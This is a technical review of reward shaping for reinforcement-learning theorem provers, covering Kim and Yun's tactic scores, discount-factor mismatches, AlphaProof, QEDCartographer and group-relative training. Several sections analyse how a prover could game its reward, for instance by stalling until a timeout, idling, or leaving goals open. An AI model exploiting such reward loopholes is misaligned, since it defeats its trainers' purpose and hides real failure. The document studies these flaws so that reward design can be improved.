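Training uses a group of four attempts per theorem and combines these scores with the kernel reward. Let g be 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise, and let φ be the score of a tactic. Every token of an attempt gets the usual group-relative advantage, and the first token of each tactic gets an additional term, φ minus the group mean of g.

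The first token usually names the tactic, such as `apply` or `have`, and largely determines what the rest of the line can do. When Kim and Yun applied the additional term to all of the tactic's tokens or only to the last one, the results were mostly worse.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 samples from a set of 3.26 million. The models wrote at most 1,024 tokens of Lean code, with no reasoning in ordinary language. Training took less than a day on four GPUs. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 first needed extra fine-tuning on 500,000 proofs, because the proofs it wrote during reinforcement learning were otherwise too poor. The table gives the share of test problems solved with 32 and with 64 attempts.

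| Model and training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Kernel reward only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Kernel reward and tactic scores | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before | 54.9% | 57.2% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| Kernel reward only | 55.3% | 57.4% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Kernel reward and tactic scores | 56.3% | 57.8% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

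Adding the tactic scores to the kernel reward improved seven of the eight results and left the eighth unchanged. The gains are between 0.4 and 1.4 points, and the standard deviations are mostly between 0.3 and 1 point, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but the direction is consistent. For STP-Lean, the tactic scores alone did worse than the combination. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, they gave 56.8%, about the same as no training.

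Removing first-error propagation from STP-Lean's reward lowered all four results by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Giving all tactics in a rejected proof the same reward of −0.1 raised the MiniF2F result with 32 attempts to 57.7% but lowered the other three. Changing the larger penalty from −0.1 to −0.5 made little difference on MiniF2F and lowered ProofNet results by up to a point.

The scores reflect whether a tactic is valid, not whether it helps. In one failed attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about an unknown function f, the trained model wrote out nine special cases of the given equation and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that cannot handle a statement of that kind. The scoring rule gives `omega` −0.1 and the nine useless special cases −0.05. A potential that estimated the chance of finishing the proof would have stayed flat while the model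 wrote those cases.

### Scores without returns

Most reinforcement learning credits an action with the return, which includes the rewards that come after it. Kim and Yun credit each tactic only with its own score. They argue that a bad step could otherwise get credit for good scores later on, which makes no sense when the proof is already invalid.

They also tried return-based credit. With it, STP-Lean solved 55.3% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts and 57.5% with 64, compared with 57.1% and 59.2% for their method. On ProofNet it solved 18.1% and 18.6%, compared with 18.6% and 19.0%. They describe this training as unstable and say that returns need a value function, or some similar estimate, to control their scale and variance. Scale is an obvious difficulty with these scores because, without discounting, the first tactic of an accepted proof would have a return of 3 if the proof had three tactics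 and 20 if it had twenty.

The intermediate potentials cancel only when training adds up the shaping rewards of an attempt, so the 1999 guarantee does not cover a method that uses each reward separately. Such a method can still be sound if the potential is very good. At γ = 1, if Φ is the model's own value function V, the reward plus V(s′) − V(s) is exactly how much better the chosen tactic is than the model's average choice in s. Scoring tactics one at a time therefore requires an accurate potential, which a method based on returns does not need.

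### Five to thirty seconds

Kim and Yun repeated the training of STP-Lean with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer and too few attempts earned a reward. The other three did much better. Overall, 15 seconds gave the best balance, and 10 and 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

It is surprising that a longer limit could do worse, since it gives Lean more time to verify a correct proof. Kim and Yun hypothesise that the shorter limits discard overly complex proofs and so teach the model to write concise ones. Longer proofs are slower to check and contain more errors, so conciseness should help on new problems. If this is right, the shorter limits improved the results because they were biased against slow proofs.

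In the experiment by Milikic and colleagues, however, 60 seconds clearly beat 13. The two results need not conflict. Kim and Yun's models write at most 1,024 tokens, and 15 seconds may be enough to check nearly every proof of that length that is worth rewarding. Milikic and colleagues' prover can write up to 30,720 tokens, including its reasoning, and learns from problems on which a 13-second limit apparently rejects useful proofs. Checking time also depends on hardware, so a limit in seconds that suits one laboratory is a poor guide for another.

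The wall-clock timeout is also the only limit on Lean's computation in Kim and Yun's setup. Their example prompt sets `maxHeartbeats` to 0, which turns off Lean's deterministic limit. Whether a slow proof earns a reward can therefore depend on how busy the machine was.

### A timeout as the milder failure

When a check exceeds 15 seconds, Kim and Yun set both the kernel reward and all the tactic scores to zero. An attempt that Lean rejects within the limit also has a kernel reward of 0, but its tactics score −0.05 or −0.1. Zero is therefore the highest score a failed attempt can receive, although it looks like a neutral default.

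Consider a group with one accepted proof, two rejected proofs and one timeout. The mean of g is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43. If the formula for the additional term applies to the zeros as it does to the other scores, the advantages are:

| Tactic | Score | Advantage on every token | Additional term on the first token | First token in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
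| Before the first error | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| From the first error on | −0.1 | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| In the attempt that timed out | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.83 |

Here the scores for timing out and making an error differ by at most 0.1, which is small next to the reward for a proof. But when all four attempts at a theorem fail, the group-relative advantage is zero and only the tactic scores remain. Training then makes the first tokens of the rejected attempts less likely and leaves the attempt that timed out alone. So on the hardest theorems, a model could reduce its penalties by writing tactics that keep Lean running for 15 seconds.

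The claim that timing out is punished less is an inference from the scoring rule. Kim and Yun report no case of a model exploiting it. They observed that accuracy rose during training and average proof length stayed stable, which makes large-scale exploitation unlikely. The stable length is weak evidence, though, because a slow proof need not be long.

Masking the attempts that time out would remove most of the incentive but would still favor them over rejected ones. Scoring their tactics at −0.05 would give them the same score as valid steps in a failed proof. Milikic and colleagues list a penalty of 0.02 for a verification timeout, which is slightly worse than an ordinary rejection if that earns 0.

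Even a penalty that small can matter in group-relative training. Suppose eight attempts at a theorem all fail, and one of them times out. The rewards are −0.02 once and 0 seven times, with a mean of −0.0025 and a standard deviation of about 0.0066. If training divides by the standard deviation, as the basic method does, the attempt that timed out has an advantage of about −2.65. A penalty of 0.002 would give the same advantage, because the division removes the scale. The model would then learn strongly to avoid slow proofs on theorems where it has nothing else to learn from.

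### A potential computed backwards

In an appendix, Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping, using two different potentials. The first is an ideal one that they do not compute. For a partial proof without errors, let q(s) be the probability that the model's next tactic is also free of errors. The value of the partial proof is the product of these probabilities over all remaining steps:

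V(s_t) = q(s_t) · q(s_{t+1}) · … · q(s_{N−1}).

Each valid tactic removes one factor from the product, so V rises along a correct proof and reaches 1 at the end. For example, if V is 0.4 and the next tactic has a 0.8 probability of being valid, a valid tactic raises V to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. At the first error, V drops to 0 and stays there. The ideal potential is V or any increasing function of it.

With Φ = V, a completed proof has potential 1 and every rejected attempt ends at 0, which is harmless with the kernel reward. An arbitrary increasing function of V is less safe. For example, with Φ = V + 1, a rejected attempt ends at potential 1, which favours failing early when γ is below 1. The model also has only two endings, success and error, so it does not define V when Lean runs out of time before finding an error.

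The actual scores match this ideal in order but not in sign. A valid tactic raises V, so its shaping reward should be positive at γ = 1, like the +0.1 in the example. Kim and Yun's rule gives the same tactic in the same state −0.05 if the proof later fails and 1 if it succeeds. The score therefore depends on what the model does afterwards, whereas a shaping reward depends only on the states before and after the step.

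The second potential is supposed to connect the actual scores to the theory. Kim and Yun take one finished attempt, set Φ(s_N) = 0, and work backwards with γ = 1 so that each difference Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) equals the score of the tactic that led from s_t to s_{t+1}. This always works and satisfies the rule that an attempt should end at potential zero, but it produces a separate potential for each attempt.

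Two attempts at one theorem show the problem. Both start with the same tactic. Lean accepts the first attempt after three correct tactics. The second has an error in its second tactic, followed by one more tactic.

| | Scores | Φ(s₀) | Φ(s₁) | Φ(s₂) | Φ(s₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted attempt | 1, 1, 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Rejected attempt | −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

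In both rows, s₀ is the bare theorem and s₁ is the theorem followed by the same first tactic. A potential has to assign one number to each state, but these numbers would have to be −3 and −2 for the first row and 0.25 and 0.20 for the second. For a third attempt that timed out, the potential would have to be 0 at every state.

Policy invariance fails because of the −Φ(s₀) term. This term is normally harmless because every attempt at a theorem shares it, but here Φ(s₀) depends on the outcome. The accepted attempt has a shaped return of 1 + 3 = 4, and the rejected one has −0.25. Setting the last potential to zero has not cancelled the sum of the scores, which is now in Φ(s₀).

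This can change which approach has the higher expected return. Under this reward, an accepted proof of three tactics returns 4 and one of ten tactics returns 11, although both have a kernel reward of 1. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time with the short proof and 40% of the time with the long one. The short proof's expected return is at most 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A failed attempt of ten tactics loses at most 1, so the long proof's expected return is at least 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.8, which is higher even though the long proof fails more often. This calculation uses the summed reward in the appendix. The training itself uses single scores and divides each attempt's contribution by its length, which weakens the incentive, and Kim and Yun's models did not write longer proofs.

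The backward construction can fit any rewards. A designer could give a prover a reward of 1 for every trivial claim it states and proves, pick any finished attempt, and compute potentials whose differences match those rewards. These rewards clearly change the best policy, so being able to compute such potentials can't be evidence of invariance. The correction that Forbes and colleagues use would deduct 3 on the last step of the accepted attempt above, whereas the backward construction deducts nothing.

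Kim and Yun write that their aim is "not to claim a formal optimality guarantee". They describe the ideal potential as a normative model of what a good local signal looks like, and they say the backward potential is not an estimate of the true value function. They use the theory to motivate the order of the three scores, which ranks success first, valid steps of a failed proof second, and steps from the first error onwards last. Their evidence for the reward comes from the benchmark results.

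## Discounted and undiscounted proof episodes

Most of the worked examples so far set γ = 1, so a proof earns the full kernel reward however late it comes. Many training systems discount, often with γ = 0.99. The choice affects how a prover weighs long proofs against short ones. The shaping reward must use the same γ as the return for the potentials to cancel.

### What γ = 1 assumes

If every step can earn up to 1, a discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, even in an attempt that goes on forever. An undiscounted return has no such limit and is guaranteed to be finite only if the attempt ends or reaches an absorbing state where every further reward is 0. The shaping rewards need the same assumption. The argument for policy invariance in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) relies on γ < 1 to shrink the last potential toward 0 in an endless attempt, so at γ = 1 the program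 has to remove that potential when the attempt ends.

In some logics, proof attempts end by themselves. In *Automated Theorem Proving in Intuitionistic Propositional Logic by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kusumoto, Yahata and Sakai (2018) trained a prover for a simple logic of "and", "or" and "implies". One standard rule for this logic can make statements longer without limit, so a search may never stop. They used a variant of the rules in which statements never get longer, which guarantees that the search ends. In Lean, a prover can keep stating trivial claims indefinitely, so a limit has to end the attempt.

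With the kernel reward alone and γ = 1, every proof earns the same return, whatever its length. Suppose one tactic closes the last goal and another rewrites it into an equivalent form, which the prover can later rewrite back. V\* is 1 before and after the rewriting, so both tactics have Q\* = 1. A prover that always chooses to rewrite never finishes, although each of its choices has the highest possible Q\*. The 1999 theorem excludes this case by assuming that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state. Treating a step limit as terminal also excludes it, because rewriting with one tactic left has Q\* = 0.

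### Shorter proofs win

When γ is below 1, a proof of n tactics has a return of γ^(n−1). Kusumoto and colleagues count the final reward one step later and get γ^n, which ranks proofs in the same order. They treat a failed attempt as a proof of infinite length, so its return is 0. Their prover solved 84% of a benchmark library within the time limit, compared with 52% for `tauto`, Coq's built-in tactic for this logic.

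With discounting, a proof still earns more than a failure, since γ^(n−1) is always positive, but the discount changes how much reliability a prover should give up for a shorter proof. Suppose one approach takes 5 tactics and succeeds half the time, while another takes 50 tactics and succeeds 60% of the time. At γ = 1, their expected returns are 0.50 and 0.60. At γ = 0.99, they are 0.48 and 0.37, and the longer approach would have to succeed about 1.6 times as often as the shorter one to be worth choosing. A designer whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible should therefore be wary of discounting.

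Discounting has an advantage for shaping because without it (γ = 1) even the ideal potential, V\*, is the same for a nearly finished proof as for a barely started one. At γ = 0.9, V\* is 1 with one tactic left, 0.9 with two and 0.81 with three.

### Two ways to mismatch γ

Let γ_F be the discount factor in the shaping reward and γ_G the one in the return. An intermediate state s_k contributes γ_G^(k−1) γ_F Φ(s_k) when the prover arrives and −γ_G^k Φ(s_k) when it leaves. The two cancel only if γ_F = γ_G. Otherwise the discounted shaping rewards sum to

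```text
γ_G^(N−1) γ_F Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ_G) Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} γ_G^(k−1) Φ(s_k)
```

Setting Φ(s_N) to zero removes the first term but not the last. Two versions of this error are easy to make:

```text
plain differences Φ(s′) − Φ(s), discounted return:
    + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(k−1) Φ(s_k)

discounted differences γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), undiscounted return:
    − (1 − γ) Σ Φ(s_k)
```

With positive potentials, the first error pays the prover for staying in promising states, and the second charges it for doing so.

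For example, suppose an attempt starts at potential 0 and its first tactic raises the potential to 0.8. The attempt passes through 50 intermediate states with that potential, then ends at potential zero on step 51. With γ = 0.99, the contributions to the return are:

| Shaping and return | First step | Next 49 steps | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both discounted | +0.79 | −0.31 | −0.48 | 0 |
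| Plain differences, discounted return | +0.80 | 0 | −0.48 | +0.32 |
| Discounted differences, undiscounted return | +0.79 | −0.39 | −0.80 | −0.40 |

With plain differences, the prover receives 0.8 at the start and repays it 50 steps later, when discounting has reduced the repayment to 0.48. This can make it worth putting off a risky tactic. Suppose the prover holds a potential φ and has a tactic that completes the proof with probability p and otherwise ends the attempt. If it waits and plays the tactic on step n, its expected return is

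φ + (p − φ) γ^(n−1).

If p is below φ, the return grows with n. For φ = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it is 0.50 on step 2 and 0.62 on step 51. With matching discount factors, it would be 0.50 on step 2 and 0.30 on step 51, so waiting would never increase the return. If Φ is the number of gaps closed, φ can be 2, and the prover gets a higher return by delaying even a tactic that is certain to work.

With discounted differences and an undiscounted return, a proof that goes through the 50 states returns 0.6, a failure returns −0.4, and giving up on the first step returns 0. The long attempt is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time, although at γ = 1 any chance of a proof should be enough. The penalty is also largest for the attempts that look most promising.

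Negative potentials reverse both signs. If Φ is minus the number of open goals and all 50 intermediate states have five goals open, the first error lowers the prover's return by 1.97 and the second raises it by 2.50, which is more than the kernel reward. Including the usual −Φ(s₀) = 1, the failed attempt returns 3.50, while the five-tactic proof of the small theorem from the start returns 2.06. The prover gets a higher return by keeping five goals open than by proving the theorem, even though the program correctly sets the last potential to zero.

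This second error could easily occur in language-model training. Group-relative training normally scores an attempt by its undiscounted total reward, but shaping code written for other kinds of reinforcement learning often has γ = 0.99 built in. Setting γ = 1 in the shaping reward removes the mismatch.

### Rewards for doing nothing

A tactic that leaves the proof state unchanged has the shaping reward

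γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = (γ − 1)Φ(s).

When a tactic leaves the potential Φ unchanged, the shaping reward is (γ − 1)Φ. At γ = 1 this is 0. At γ = 0.99 it is −0.008 if the potential is 0.8, but +0.05 if it is −5. If the potential is minus the number of open goals, a prover with five open goals would therefore earn a small reward for every tactic that achieves nothing. Bahrpeyma similarly points out that single steps in a loop can have positive shaping rewards even though the loop brings no advantage overall.

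The ending cancels the advantage of idling if it has potential zero and the discount factors match. T idle steps contribute −(1 − γ^T)Φ(s) and the ending then contributes −γ^T Φ(s), so the sum is −Φ(s) for every T. With Φ(s) = −5, ending the attempt at once contributes 5. After 50 idle steps, the prover has gained 1.97 and the ending contributes 3.03, for the same total. If the attempt instead keeps its last potential when it ends, idling leaves the prover 1.97 better off.

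Even with a correct ending, a learner receives the idle rewards long before it has learned what endings are worth. Müller and Kudenko show that small changes in potential can produce rewards with the wrong sign for the same reason. For instance, if the potential is minus the number of open goals and γ = 0.9, a prover with ten open goals that opens an eleventh earns 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = +0.1. With positive potentials, small improvements earn negative rewards instead. An improvement has to exceed Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ to earn a positive reward. That threshold is about 0.008 when γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.8. In a sketch with 200 gaps, closing one raises the share closed by only 0.005, so the prover would receive a negative reward for closing it.

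Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to replace Φ with a potential that grows exponentially, such as 32^Φ. The smallest improvement in Φ that earns a positive shaping reward is then the same in every state, about 0.003 at γ = 0.99. If Φ is a share between 0 and 1, dividing the new potential by 32 keeps it at or below 1 without changing the sign of any shaping reward. The problem doesn't arise at γ = 1, because the shaping reward at each step before the episode ends is exactly the change in potential.

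### A constant reward for every step

Suppose a designer gives the prover a constant reward c on every step, such as a small penalty to encourage short proofs. A constant potential K produces the shaping reward γK − K, so setting K = c/(γ − 1) seems to have the same effect and leave the best policy unchanged. With c = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, K is 10.

Müller and Kudenko point out that the equivalence breaks down when attempts end. The potential has to be zero there, so correct shaping would give the last step −K = −10, whereas the designer's penalty gives it −0.1 like any other step. Over N steps, the penalties add up to

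c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) = γ^N K − K.

The boundary term γ^N K depends on the length of the attempt and vanishes from the sum only if the attempt never ends. A step penalty is thus equivalent to shaping with a potential of K at every ending, and it can change which policy is best.

With the kernel reward and a penalty of 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99, a proof of 10 tactics returns −0.04 and a proof of 11 returns −0.14. An invalid tactic that ends the attempt on the first step returns −0.10. If the shortest proof of a theorem takes 11 tactics or more, the best policy is therefore to fail immediately. At γ = 1, no constant potential can reproduce the penalty, because a constant cancels out of every difference in potential.

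Müller and Kudenko add constants to potentials only in non-terminal states. This preserves the best policy in theory, but it can still disrupt learning. In one test, a learner crossed a 25-by-25 grid with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and a limit of 250 steps. They lowered the potentials of all non-terminal states by 20, which cancelled the −1 on ordinary steps but added 20 to the reward for every ending. They also counted reaching the step limit as an ending. Some runs kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out, since a learner that doesn't observe the elapsed time can attribute this reward to the square itself. Runs either learned the task very quickly or did not learn it within the 250,000 training steps.

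### AlphaProof's penalty for every tactic

AlphaProof does not discount its reward of −1 per tactic. This reward would favour giving up if the prover could stop early and failed attempts counted in training, because an attempt that stopped after 3 tactics would return −3 and a proof of 20 tactics would return −20. But the prover has no move for giving up, and its search stops when Lean verifies a proof or the budget runs out. Before updating the network, Hubert and colleagues discard the attempts that ran out of budget. The network learns which tactics led to finished proofs and how many tactics remained at each point, so training never compares a failed attempt's return with a proof's.

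AlphaProof therefore learns to predict how long a proof will be if the search finds one, not how likely the search is to find it. These estimates are probably too optimistic for hard goals, because the search tends to finish only the proofs that are short enough to fit within the budget.

Failures still affect what AlphaProof works on next. An attempt starts with a budget of 250 search simulations, and each recent failure on the same theorem multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000. A theorem still unsolved after eight attempts has a lower priority. AlphaProof also tries to disprove the statement in half its attempts, so a false statement can still yield a finished proof of its negation.

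During search, AlphaProof converts its tactic counts into discounted values. If V is minus the estimated number of tactics left, the score of a tactic includes the term

γ^(−V−1),

where Hubert and colleagues set γ to 0.99. For an estimate of 5 tactics this gives 0.99⁴, or 0.96, which is what a five-tactic proof would return under the kernel reward with the same discount. For 50 tactics it gives 0.61. A tactic that the search has not yet tried starts with the estimate for its parent state plus 32 extra tactics, which multiplies this term by about 0.72.

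Counting tactics and discounting rank two proofs of known length in the same order, but they can disagree when the length is uncertain. Suppose one approach always takes 20 tactics, while another takes 2 tactics half the time and 50 the other half. The first has the better average return when tactics are counted, −20 against −26, but the second is better with discounting at γ = 0.9, by 0.45 to 0.14, because the chance of a very short proof outweighs the risk of a very long one. At γ = 0.99 the first is ahead again, by 0.83 to 0.80. A proof of infinite length has a return of 0 with discounting but minus infinity with a reward of −1 per tactic, so a system that counts tactics needs a separate rule for failures.

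### QEDCartographer's values without rewards

In QEDCartographer, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues keep discounting and remove the reward altogether. They object to handmade progress rewards because a prover may settle on `exfalso` or on endlessly applying a tactic that cannot fail, such as the simplifying tactic `simpl`. This objection applies to bonuses that the prover keeps. It is weaker against potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero, although a poor potential can still slow learning.

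QEDCartographer learns the value of each goal from the values of the goals that a tactic leaves behind:

```text
V(goal) = max over tactics of [ γ × product of V(remaining goals) ]
```

A tactic that closes a goal leaves no subgoals, so the product of the subgoal values is an empty product, which equals 1. A goal that needs one tactic therefore has value γ, as if the prover had received a reward of 1 for closing it. Kusumoto and colleagues had already multiplied the values of separate goals, but they used an explicit reward of 1 for the finished proof.

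The same equation handles `exfalso`. Training assigns zero to a goal on which every proposed tactic fails, and the equation passes that zero back to any tactic that led there. Such a goal is a dead end for this prover, though another prover might have a tactic that works. Discounting handles the endless `simpl`. If the only available tactic leaves the goal unchanged, the equation becomes V = γV, and for γ below 1 the only solution is 0. At γ = 1, any V satisfies it, so the equation could not identify the dead end.

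A network learns these values, starting from the lengths of human proofs. It then practises on goals taken from inside those proofs. At first it supplies only the last tactic of a proof, then the last two, and so on. The main training set contained 15,005 goals whose human proofs took three to five tactics. To keep the estimates from drifting, part of every training batch uses the shortest proof known so far for each goal.

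The search converts a value back into the number of tactics still expected by taking its logarithm to base γ. It always continues the partial proof with the lowest total of tactics used and tactics still expected. In the example n + 0 = n, the network first estimates a total of 4.0 for `intros` and 6.0 for `induction n`, so the search tries `intros`. The best continuation after `intros` has an estimate of 6.1, so the search goes back to `induction n` and finds the proof. The earlier prover Proverbot9001, which tries the most probable tactics first, runs out of time on the same example.

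With the same search budget, QEDCartographer proved 186 more theorems than Proverbot9001, an increase of 11%. On theorems that both proved, its proofs averaged 5.86 tactics against 7.88, and finding them took 33.7 search steps against 45.9. Some of this advantage comes from the search method, which ranks partial proofs by their estimated value plus the number of tactics already used. Compared with ranking by value alone, this proved 148 more theorems and produced proofs that were 13% shorter. The values also help without search. Choosing the tactic with the best value at each step proved 97.6% of 3,743 goals, compared with 92.8% when choosing the most probable tactic.

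Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also tried γ = 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on a smaller test of 507 theorems. At 0.5 the prover found 94 proofs with an average length of 7.2 tactics, and at 0.99 it found 99 with an average of 8.5. They found no significant relationship between γ and the number of theorems proved, proof length or search length. Four settings are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the design suggests that any effect is weak, because taking the logarithm of a target value to base γ gives the same number of tactics whatever γ is. In this system γ mainly affects how easily the network can learn its targets. A goal that is ten tactics from a proof has a target value of 0.001 at γ = 0.5 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99.

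## Group-relative training: when correct shaping cancels and leftovers are kept on purpose

Correct shaping, in which every attempt ends at potential zero and the shaping reward and the return use the same γ, has no effect when a program trains with GRPO and gives each attempt one total score. Some designers therefore deliberately keep leftover potential at the end of attempts, because it is the only part of the shaping that still affects training.

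### The group mean removes the starting potential

Under the zero rule, attempt i has the total R_i − Φ(s₀), where R_i is its kernel reward. All attempts in a group start from the same theorem, so the group mean contains −Φ(s₀) as well:

```text
[R_i − Φ(s₀)] − mean[R − Φ(s₀)]  =  R_i − mean[R]
```

Subtracting the same number from every reward also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the cancellation holds whether or not an implementation divides by it. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) mentions skipping the division as an alternative.

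Let Φ be minus the number of open gaps in the sketch, so Φ(s₀) = −3. The three attempts then have these totals and advantages at γ = 1:

| Attempt | Kernel reward | Total, zero rule | Total, leftover kept | Advantage, kernel reward | Advantage, zero rule | Advantage, leftover kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, three gaps closed | 1 | 4 | 4 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +1.22 |
| B, two gaps closed | 0 | 3 | 2 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
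| C, no gaps closed | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.22 |

The zero rule reproduces the kernel-reward advantages exactly. If shaping changes the outcome of such a run by more than chance, the cause is leftover potential or some other accounting error, such as a mismatched γ.

Shaping subtracts the same constant from every total in a group only if the attempts share a starting state. If a group instead mixes attempts from several half-finished proofs of one theorem, an attempt that starts with two gaps closed has a different amount subtracted than one that starts with none. This changes individual advantages but doesn't favour any tactic on average, because the prover did not choose where it started.

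### Credit per step: shaping as a baseline

Some programs credit each step with the rewards that follow it instead of the attempt's total. At γ = 1 and with the zero rule, the shaped return from step t onwards is

```text
Σ_{k=t}^{N−1} [ r_{k+1} + Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k) ]
    = R + Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_t)
    = R − Φ(s_t)
```

The subtracted Φ(s_t) depends on the state in which the prover picks its tactic, but not on the tactic it picks. Such a number is a *baseline*, and it leaves the average update unchanged. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇log π(a|s), which makes tactic a more likely in state s, multiplied by the credit. Averaged over the tactics the model might pick, the baseline contributes

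−Φ(s) Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), on training a humanoid robot to run, likewise notes that potential-based rewards leave policy gradients unaffected. The result resembles Wiewiora's for Q-learning, where shaping amounts to a different set of initial estimates.

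For example, suppose the potential Φ is the share of gaps closed, and the model has closed two of three, so Φ = 2/3. It picks tactic X 80% of the time and tactic Y 20% of the time, and both lead to failure. Either choice gets a credit of −2/3. In a softmax model, picking X lowers X's score by 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.13, and picking Y raises X's score by 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. The model picks X four times as often, so the changes cancel over many attempts. They may not cancel in a single batch, so an all-fail group can produce an update under correct shaping, but that update is only noise.

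A good baseline reduces noise elsewhere. If the model finishes the proof from this state half the time, the credit for its next tactic depends on Φ as follows:

| Potential of the state | Credit if the proof succeeds | Credit if it fails | Average squared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no shaping | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, the true chance of success | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2/3, the share of gaps closed | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0.28 |
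| 2, the number of gaps closed | −1 | −2 | 2.50 |

A larger average square usually means noisier updates. The share of gaps closed does nearly as well here as the true chance of success, and the raw count does much worse than no shaping. These differences shrink if the program also subtracts a group mean at each step, because that removes what the attempts have in common.

Even a learned baseline may help only a little. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One of their variants learned to predict the chance of success partway through a solution and subtracted the prediction from the final reward, as shaping with Φ = V would. Over 24 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it finished 0.7 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO for the same number of generated tokens.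 Fitting the predictor added about a quarter to the training time, and for equal training time the variant was 0.7 points behind. A potential computed from Lean's list of goals would take less computation but would usually predict success less well.

### A zero total can still produce an update

Kim and Yun credit each tactic with only its own score. If a program does the same with shaping rewards, the zero rule no longer protects the policy. Singh and colleagues give a minimal example, a two-token attempt with potentials 0, 1 and 0. Its shaping rewards are +1 and −1, which sum to zero. The table compares three ways of using these rewards when the kernel reward is 0.

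| Credit for a step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Average effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the attempt | 0 | 0 | None |
| Rewards from that step onwards | 0 | −1 | None |
| Reward of that step alone | +1 | −1 | Favours entering the state with potential 1 |

In the last row, whichever tactic comes second gets the −1. If every tactic there ends the attempt, they all get −1, so it doesn't favor any of them over the others. The tactic that led to the promising state keeps its +1. If `exfalso` raises the potential from 0.1 to 0.9, it gets a shaping reward of 0.8 under this scheme, and the later −0.9 goes to a tactic that had nothing to do with the mistake.

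Singh and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the gradients of the sampled tokens in a batch are linearly independent, token-level credit gives the same update as some weighting of whole attempts only when the credit is constant within each attempt. Credit that varies within an attempt therefore moves the model in a direction that whole-attempt scores can't produce, even if the credit sums to zero.

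Such credit is sound in principle when Φ is the model's own value function V, and Singh and colleagues tested a close approximation. They cut each solution into six segments, sampled continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the success rate. After equal numbers of updates, training with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO. But the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens, and at equal token counts it scored 14.3 points lower.

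The weight also matters, because single-step credit can do harm at a high weight even when the potential is accurate. In a separate set of runs with equal numbers of updates, adding the segment credit with a low weight gave results equivalent to ordinary GRPO within 3 points. With a high weight, the model lost 12.4 points, even though the credit still pointed in the right direction when measured on fresh samples.

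### Why a designer might keep the leftover

Cipollone and colleagues kept nonzero terminal potentials so that failed attempts would not all score the same. Their potential comes from a simplified version of the task, such as a map of rooms in place of exact positions, and they wanted it to provide guidance even when an attempt failed. As a safeguard, they trained a second learner on the original rewards alone. Group-relative training has no such second learner. It normally trains a single model on its own recent attempts, so any distortion from the leftover potential directly affects the prover.

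For GRPO the tie has a worse consequence, because a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing. If the model proves a theorem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no proof with probability (1 − p)^G:

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

Kim and Yun's Lean prover trains with groups of 4 and *Leanabell-Prover* with groups of 32. A common remedy is to discard the uninformative groups and sample more. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), for example, collects samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer holds a full batch. At a success rate of 1% and a group size of 8, the program would need about thirteen groups to get one that contains a proof.

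Finer comparisons don't help by themselves. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts still gives the same credit to all of those actions in failed attempts, because the rewards that follow are all 0.

Zheng and colleagues' own method estimates a state's potential as the average return of all the group's visits to it. If four attempts reach the same proof state and one of them finds a proof, that state has potential 1/4. A tactic that moves to it from a state with potential 1/8 gets +1/8, even in an attempt that later fails. On the last step, the final reward replaces the next potential, so the differences over an attempt sum to R − Φ(s₀), with no terminal potential left over. The researchers use each difference separately, after standardising it against others from the same state, and do not claim policy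 invariance. They tested the method on simulated household and shopping tasks. When every attempt fails, all the estimated potentials are 0, so the method can distinguish between failures only if the group also contains a success.

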